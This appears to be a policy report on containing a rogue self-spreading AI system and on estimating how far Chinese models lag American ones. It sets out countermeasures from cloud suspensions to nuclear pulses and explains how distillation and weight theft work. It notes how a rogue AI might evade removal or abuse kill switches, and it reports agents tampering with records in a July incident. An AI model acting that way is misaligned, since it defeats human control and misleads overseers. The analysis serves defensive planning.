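In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted hackers' programs from hundreds of computers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program. The hackers had left these small programs behind so they could return whenever they liked. The FBI deleted each one by sending a command through it. The FBI didn't look for anything else the hackers had installed or repair the original flaw, so a computer could be infected again if its owner did nothing.

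Later operations were larger. In August 2023 the FBI and foreign police took over the network that controlled Qakbot, malicious software on more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the infected machines to its own servers, which sent them a program that cut them off from Qakbot's operators. By December, Microsoft had seen Qakbot in new attacks. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had removed PlugX, a spying tool it linked to China, from about 4,258 American computers. That operation began in August 2024 and needed nine warrants.

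The precedents show that a government can legally clean private computers on a large scale with little damage, but they are less encouraging about speed. The FBI had time to study each program and test its removal command, and PlugX had a built-in way to delete itself. An AI system might change its behaviour after the first few removals, and the FBI would need foreign help to reach copies abroad. Removal would work best together with patching, so that the system couldn't simply come back.

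### Cloud providers and networks

Cloud companies rent out a large share of the chips that a self-spreading AI would need. If investigators can describe what the system looks like when it runs, providers can search for it, stop the machines it is using and close the accounts that pay for them. The account holders may be victims, like the Modal customer in July, so providers should save the evidence and help them regain access.

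This measure could remove many copies within hours, but only from the companies that take part. A small provider may lack the staff to search its machines, and one in an unfriendly country may refuse. Some providers also promise customers that nobody can look inside their rented machines. Governments could prepare by agreeing with the largest providers on whom to call at night and what evidence would justify a search. Gruetzemacher groups this kind of measure with wider restrictions on computing, such as shutting down a whole cloud region.

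The next step is to disconnect networks. A data centre can cut its outside links quickly, which stops the copies inside from spreading or attacking anyone else. The copies may keep running, though, and staff may lose the remote tools they need to remove them. A country could also divide its network into sections, so that an infection in one can't easily reach the others. Without preparation this would be slow and chaotic, because many private companies own the connections.

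The harm from disconnection grows quickly with the size of the area cut off and the length of the outage. CISA was willing to have some agencies offline for a few days during the SolarWinds clean-up. Gruetzemacher warns that an outage of several days across a region or country could badly disrupt supply chains, because deliveries depend heavily on computers. Disconnection can also come too late. If a copy has already reached another country, the first country suffers all the disruption and the system still survives.

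### An AI to hunt the system

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same computers as the rogue system and use up their processing power, leaving less for it to run on. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue system.

A hunter would have to break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer doubts that anyone could build one that defeats such an opponent and stays under control. Strict limits might make the hunter too weak, while loose ones might let it become a second rogue system. The digital vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue system might find and use it.

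The hunter would have an important advantage because a government could give it whole data centres, while a rogue system has to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Partly for this reason, Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. That ranking seems fair, but the other two options set a low standard. The FBI's removal tools sent fixed commands that its staff had tested. A hunter would make its own decisions on other people's computers, and a mistake in a hospital could do more harm than the copy it was trying to remove.

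### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no single off switch, so Vermeer looks at three ways to disrupt it: interfering with how networks find routes to one another, with how computers look up website names, or with the physical links.

Disrupting the routes would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States. The domain name system is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many computers keep their own copies of the information. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses instead of names, which exist because people find the numbers hard to remember.

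Cutting physical links would be more thorough. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would still work, and he thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to help.

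All three methods would leave existing copies running. People would then have to find and delete them without the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled to operate. A shutdown could still help if the copies depended on one another or were about to spread much further, but otherwise it might hurt the defenders more than the system.

### A high-altitude nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a large area. The pulse is meant to destroy the machines the AI runs on, or at least their electricity supply.

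A single detonation would affect more than a million square kilometres, but strong effects would cover only about a tenth of that. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between detonations.

Even then the machines might survive. A windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a real pulse would do without setting one off. The power grid would probably suffer more than the data centres, so people could lose electricity, water and communications while a well-protected AI kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

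Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials know which data centres hold the copies, they can cut the power there. If they don't, they can't know whether the pulse would reach the copies. It is hard to think of a case between these two in which using nuclear weapons would make sense.

He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit any further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would first cut the system off from computing power and networks, because a hunter can't do that immediately, and then use the hunter to clear out what remains. If the hunter goes first, the rogue system can keep spreading while the two fight. Starting with the shutdown may leave the hunter unable to reach the infected machines or receive an order to stop. Disconnecting small sections and cleaning them one at a time would avoid the worst of both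 problems, but it requires dividing the network beforehand.

### Matching the measure to the incident

Gruetzemacher's main proposal is a scheme for deciding how far to escalate a response. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He thinks only the first kind needs a response plan. For the second, he wants governments to change the conditions in advance, for example by keeping physical off switches for power stations that no software can override.

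He then divides the manageable incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, the AI deliberately works against human control, so officials should increase the pressure in steps and keep each measure in place until they have checked that it worked. In an accidental incident, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, as in a stock market crash caused by automated trading. For accidental incidents he recommends circuit breakers, which stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have. These are automatic cut-offs that trip at a preset limit and are easy to reset.

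Both kinds of incident fall into three classes of severity:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local action, up to the disruption of one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, automatic kill switches |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing networks, shutting down cloud regions, disabling robots |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting off electricity and industrial production |

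It makes sense to require stronger evidence for more harmful measures. But officials would struggle to use the classes in a crisis, because each class is defined by the response the incident deserves. An official would have to decide whether to shut down a cloud region before they could classify the incident, so the class couldn't help them make that decision.

The July incident was hard to classify. In hindsight it belonged in class 0, because OpenAI could stop its own agents. But on 16 July investigators didn't know whose agent it was, so they couldn't have ruled out class 1. The incident is also hard to classify by cause. The agents' tampering with records looks adversarial, but their unplanned coordination is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident.

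Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are not clear-cut. For example, his paper lists "countermeasure AI" among the class 0 measures, but a footnote puts Vermeer's AI tools in class 1. He also leaves out how officials would detect an incident or confirm its cause.

The scheme also needs a better threshold. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage the measures would do. That threshold would be right only if the measures always worked. If a shutdown has only a 10% chance of stopping the system, the damage it might prevent has to be more than ten times the damage it would do. Vermeer's doubts about the most extreme options are therefore a reason to set their thresholds much higher than Gruetzemacher does.

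Officials could get more use from questions they can answer early, such as whether anyone has the power to stop every known copy, whether new copies are appearing faster than defenders can remove them, and how quickly officials could undo a measure if they were wrong. A cloud provider can suspend a suspicious account on fairly weak evidence because it can restore the account the same day. Cutting a country's electricity would need far stronger evidence, however the incident was classified.

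Circuit breakers are the most practical part of the proposal, at least for AI data centres. A company could install one that disconnects a group of agents when they contact unapproved outside machines, without first working out whether the agents' goal is harmful. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect if they malfunction. That is sensible for a research computer but could be dangerous for a hospital that relies on the same network.

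He also stresses that containing a system does not remove it. If officials reconnect everything while dormant copies remain, the system can start spreading again. The only sure protection would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected, but pressure to restore services would make both very hard. Stocks of food and medicine, along with backup power, would give officials more time. They could then reconnect the network one section at a time, waiting to see whether copies reappear before reconnecting the next.

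## Judging how far behind rival powers are

Patches, backup power and network barriers take time to prepare, and how much time a country has depends partly on when a rival will have a model as dangerous as the best one at home. Analysts usually express this as a capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's. Nearly all published estimates compare China with the United States. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese models six to seven months behind, close to the estimate of about seven months that was common in spring.

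### How an intelligence service makes an estimate

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | The least that the rival can do | Anything a developer hasn't released |
| Counting chips and electricity | How large a model the rival could train | Smuggled chips, machines rented abroad, copied or stolen models |
| Reading papers and following hiring | Which methods a laboratory uses and who works there | Methods it keeps to itself |
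| Spies and intercepted messages | Possibly the unreleased models themselves | Any laboratory where the service has no source |

Testing a rival's models gives the firmest evidence, and it is easy when the rival publishes the weights. But a laboratory may already have a better model that it hasn't released. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, a foreign analyst who tested only released American models would have underestimated the frontier.

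Chip counts help in judging how far behind a rival is, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips whether or not the developer releases it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past. The observed lag is only about half as long, so chip counts alone would overstate it. The institute thinks distillation accounts for most of the difference.

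Chip counts are also uncertain, partly because of smuggling. One network diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China through south-east Asia, according to the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026). A country's total electricity generation is an even poorer guide to its AI capacity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that, and spare power is no use for AI without chips. Power use can be more revealing at a single site, since satellites can spot a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment.

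Papers can mislead people who don't read them closely. In early 2025 many people were astonished that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. DeepSeek had explained in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Hiring changes more slowly and is harder to hide, but it is little help in judging any particular model.

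Only spies and intercepted messages are likely to reveal an unreleased model directly. An engineer could describe what is in training, or an email could contain test results. But such sources are rare and may exaggerate, and an intelligence agency can't check their claims without the model. American agencies haven't said what they have learned about Chinese laboratories this way, so their classified estimates could be quite different from the published ones.

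Chinese intelligence has the same problem with American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that in September the head of China's state security ministry, Chen Yixin, singled out Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find and use software flaws. Chinese analysts can open accounts to test publicly released models. To assess a model that only selected partners can use, they would have to rely on spies or on published tests such as AISI's.

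### Why published estimates disagree

Some estimates compare test scores. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the US and China at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

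Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April. On one mathematics test it got 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%, but that test may be too easy to reveal a gap. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. It assumes that a model of ability *a* has a 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)) chance of completing a task of difficulty *d*. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

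To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looked for the date when the best American model was about as good as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing any results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores.

The most likely reason for the difference is that developers know the public tests and can train for them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a later Chinese model, says that many AI companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they trail. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

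CAISI also belongs to a government department that wants American AI to look good, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. The eight-month figure is believable because the other study of private tests found much the same. The widening gap in CAISI's chart is more doubtful, since an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding fairly steady.

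The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been only four months behind closed ones since January. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the second compares types of model rather than countries.

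All these figures measure the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Defenders would rather know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which can be a different length of time. If American models have just improved sharply, China may need longer than the measured lag to catch up.

The Financial Times article, an opinion piece by a former National Security Council official, overlooked this difference. It assumed that the seven-month lag in spring was how long America had to strengthen its digital infrastructure before China could match Mythos Preview. In July, scaling01 used the trend in Chinese models to project that they would reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The seven months ran out in November, and in December 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on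 American chips* still expected a Chinese equal "within months". Seven months was a poor forecast, though treating it as a deadline did no harm to anyone repairing software.

### DeepSeek R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that China had caught up. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

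They had some reason to, since the gap between open and closed models in the comparison of 17 benchmarks was smallest around then. R1 was also good at what people try first with a chatbot, such as general knowledge. When CAISI later tested it alongside newer models, R1 got 87.5% on a broad knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. But it solved only 16.7% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%, and 25.4% of a set of real software repairs, compared with GPT-5's 63%.

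GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so these scores overstate the gap as it was in January 2025. They do show that R1 was weak at long practical tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models of summer 2026. That is surely an exaggeration, but someone who looked at what R1 could do on a computer would have been much less alarmed than investors were.

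CAISI's first big test of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, compared R1 and two later versions with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was again widest in software and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". Seven months later, CAISI found a lag of only about eight months, which is too small a lead to call dominance.

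### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the American government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that security researchers said GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models at finding software flaws, though it was behind at other tasks, which the headline does not mention.

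CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) only partly supports the narrower claim. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. Overall, it was about as good as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cyber tasks, it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it about four months behind.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
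|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws | 21% | 38% | 57% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39% | 48% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 61% | 80% |
| Olympiad-style mathematics | 99% | 97% | 99.5% |

CAISI's main cyber tests didn't measure how well the models find new flaws. In the first test in the table, the model gets a known flaw and has to build an attack that uses it. GLM-5.2 could be very good at finding flaws but mediocre at exploiting them, so the researchers and CAISI may both be right. Either ability matters to defenders, because a criminal who is good at exploiting flaws may only need help finding them.

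CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, which ordinary users can't do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests of building attacks, and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. A criminal gang may therefore get more help from a Chinese model that is four months behind than from a better American one that refuses. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a foreign intelligence service that can steal weights or train its own models.

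### Kimi K3

A month later, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat both in a test of building web pages. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

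By September, K3 had dropped to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. A ranking is a bad measure of lag, since it depends on who released something that month. In July, scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty was leading American companies to hold back their best models. If so, American restrictions on releases had made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was and contributed to the impression that China had caught up.

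The lag also depended on the index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 calculated, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. K3 was particularly good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the first index. Epoch's index covers a wider range of tasks and accounts for how hard each test is, so the longer lag is the better estimate of general ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary Epoch score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

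On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the results of a joint test of K3's cyber abilities. K3 scored 32% on the test of building attacks. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

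However, K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, in April, so by that measure China was only about three months behind. By average number of steps, K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 and was five months old. Completing the whole attack matters more if an attacker can keep trying until something works, while the average matters more if each failure might alert the defenders. The three-month estimate is also much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

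### What a seven-month lag means

How much less a rival's models can do depends on how fast the frontier is moving as well as on the lag in months. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind the frontier is 7/3.6, or about 1.94, doublings behind, and can complete tasks about 26% as long (2^(−1.94)). If the best American models can do a 24-hour task, the rival's can do one of about six hours.

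| Estimate | Lag in months | Length of task, compared with the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 | 73–79% |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only (CAISI) | 4 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 on Epoch's index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 | 36–43% |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | 6 | 31% |
| Average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 | 21% |
| Seven months, plus two for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | 9 | 18% |

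METR's figure mostly covers software tasks, so the last column is only a rough guide to anything else. The column is also based on the assumption that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, just later.

The same lag means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If task length doubled only every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in late 2025, a model seven months behind could still handle tasks 55% as long as the leading model could. If progress speeds up, that difference can grow even while the lag stays at seven months. Defenders would still have seven months, however much the models improve in that time.

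Estimates from the end of 2026 are close to those from spring. 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Epoch put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind and thought the lag could grow to nine. On one ranking, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. ChinaTalk adds two months, a personal guess, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Adjusting upward for this seems right.

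### What CAISI has left unpublished

The public may not see many more government tests to check these figures against. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models for the government. At the end of the month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

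The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out in July despite the instruction, but neither has a section measuring how far the models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions, as earlier reports did. In December 2025, for example, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of these positions when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick about the omission and pointed out that CAISI was supposed to study this under the administration's own AI plan.

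For judging the lag, it matters more that the K3 test was preliminary, covered only cyber and not biology, and gave no overall estimate. The centre has since stopped publishing, and there is no public sign that the American government has tested GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Secrecy may make sense for details that would help an attacker, but it makes less sense for an overall estimate of the lag, since politicians will quote a figure anyway and can choose whichever suits them.

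### Fear of China and hidden progress

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December that American fear of China goes beyond what the evidence supports. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological, because people who worry about losing a race look for signs that they are losing it, even though the tests keep showing China months behind.

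Much of the evidence commentators cite for China's strength in AI is weak. They point to researchers who have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They also point to China's huge supply of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and American and Chinese laboratories train largely on the same internet. Qian thinks people are mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and a few examples for the overall pattern.

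This is a good argument about the public evidence, but the usual reply concerns unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was quite possible that the Chinese had excellent models in private, and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

Stamos is right that released models can't rule out a secret Chinese model well ahead of the public ones. But such a model would need a great many chips, which China is short of, and its developer would have to give up the customers and prestige that a release would bring. A state programme might accept that loss. A stolen American model is more worrying, because a thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it. Theft could eliminate the lag overnight without changing the figures that Qian cites.

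How much weight officials should give to a rival's possible hidden progress depends on what they are deciding. Repairing a power company's software is useful whether China is two months behind or nine, so it makes sense to plan for two. Expensive measures that would be hard to reverse need better evidence than the possibility of hidden progress, which always exists.

American intelligence has both overestimated and underestimated rivals before. In the late 1950s it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and the US Air Force, which wanted more weapons of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed very few missiles. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true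 number was probably lower.

A decade earlier, American analysts had made the opposite error. In 1949 they thought the most likely date for a first Soviet atomic bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with the help of designs its spies had stolen.

Satellites settled the argument over missiles because they could photograph missile sites. Model weights can't be seen that way, but a hidden AI programme might still leave traces. An intelligence service could look for a large data centre with no known customers, leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or cyberattacks that show more skill than any public Chinese model has. Finding none of these would make a secret lead less likely, but how much less depends on how well the service can observe China.

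## How rival powers copy a new system

A hidden AI programme might leave few traces until late, so it helps to know how a rival would catch up. China has had a strong reason to try since 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners.

### China's reaction to Mythos

Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic said about the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. A security researcher who spoke anonymously to one Chinese outlet thought the main change was that serious cyberattacks would need much less skill.

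Anthropic's motives drew more doubt. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company warning that evil nations would soon have such a model and then collecting "protection money" from everyone who wanted to be defended. Sceptics outside China also questioned whether the model was so special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking tests. That is unlikely to have reassured Beijing, since it meant two American companies had such a model.

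Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, would leave Chinese security firms to find and repair flaws without Mythos, even though Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones. They are partly right. Anyone in China can install the repairs that partners make to open-source programs, but a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and the partners have no reason to examine software that only Chinese organisations use.

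Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to attack China. They also resented that Anthropic wouldn't sell China access even for ordinary work (The Next Web, *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, argued that China should build its own equivalent (Outlook India, *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*). In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang promised an equivalent before the end of the year (ChinaTalk, *China's Mythos Moment*).

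### Four ways to catch up

| Route | Cost | Time | What the copier doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model | Months to years | Anything except the knowledge that it can work |
| Published research and open weights | Little to obtain, but chips to use them | Hours to download a model, months to apply a new method | Whatever the developer kept private |
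| Distillation | Perhaps a few million dollars for the answers, plus training | Weeks to months | Abilities the model refuses to show, and much of what it learned by trial and error |
| Theft of weights | A spying operation, plus chips to run the model | Unknown for the theft, then perhaps days | The ability to build the next model |

Independent development gets easier once someone has shown that a system is possible, because rivals know the work can succeed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories had their own versions within months.

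Even a laboratory that knew exactly how to copy a new system would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. The laboratory would also need chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Published research saves a laboratory from repeating other people's failed experiments, and open weights save it from training a model from scratch. The leader can use the same papers and models, which limits how much they help a follower catch up. They do spread progress within China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's skills, the others can copy them from its open model.

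A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its safeguards hide. The thief doesn't get the data, methods and staff that produced it, so the stolen copy gradually falls behind. Notes on training methods are much smaller than a file of weights and easier to smuggle out, but a rival needs many chips to use them. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights, so most of the evidence on copying concerns distillation.

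### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that someone copies is called the teacher and the new one the student. A laboratory in China that wants to copy Anthropic's Claude would typically do the following:

1. Get access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratory opens accounts under false details or buys access from resellers known as "transfer stations".
2. Choose a skill, such as repairing software, and send the teacher many thousands of varied tasks.
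3. Save the answers, along with as much of the teacher's step-by-step reasoning as it can obtain.
4. Throw out wrong, repeated or useless answers, perhaps using the teacher to check them.
5. Train the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
6. Give the student problems to solve for itself and reward it when it succeeds, which is called reinforcement learning.

In step 5, the student processes part of an answer and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to increase *p*, the probability it assigned to the token the teacher produced. The error for that token is −ln *p*, so raising *p* from 10% to 50% cuts the error from 2.3 to 0.7. Over billions of tokens, the student learns to write, and to some extent reason, like the teacher.

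An older and more exact form of distillation trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders can't do this with a hosted model, because the developer doesn't reveal those probabilities. Many developers also hide the model's reasoning, so copiers ask the model to explain, step by step, how it might have reached an answer it has already given.

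Claude's answers are cheap compared with a frontier training run. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million to $4 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. It could cost far less through a transfer station, since some sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. DeepSeek trained R1 on only about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers, by an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites, so Moonshot and MiniMax would have got 23 to 63 times as many.

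But a student model with too few weights can't fully match its teacher. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten.

The main dispute is about step 6. In reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied answers mostly provide a starting point and the big gains come afterwards. CNAS replies that a copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for grading. Interconnects calls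 it very unlikely that those grades were used in a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was so scattered.

Distillation therefore seems to let a laboratory start reinforcement learning earlier and with a better model, but it still has to supply the chips and expertise itself. Microsoft AI (2026) reported training a strong reasoning model without distilling anyone else's, so distillation isn't essential, at least for a company with Microsoft's resources.

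### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June, it told senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

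| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning by agents |

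The Alibaba campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, and each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could send that many, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot individually. Anthropic instead noticed patterns across accounts, such as near-identical requests and shared payment methods. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

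In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian left out Fable's first release, from 9 to 12 June, but he is probably right that Fable can't have been the main source of K3's abilities. Still, a company that could switch its traffic as fast as MiniMax did would have had time to train K3 on some of Fable's answers in the last stages.

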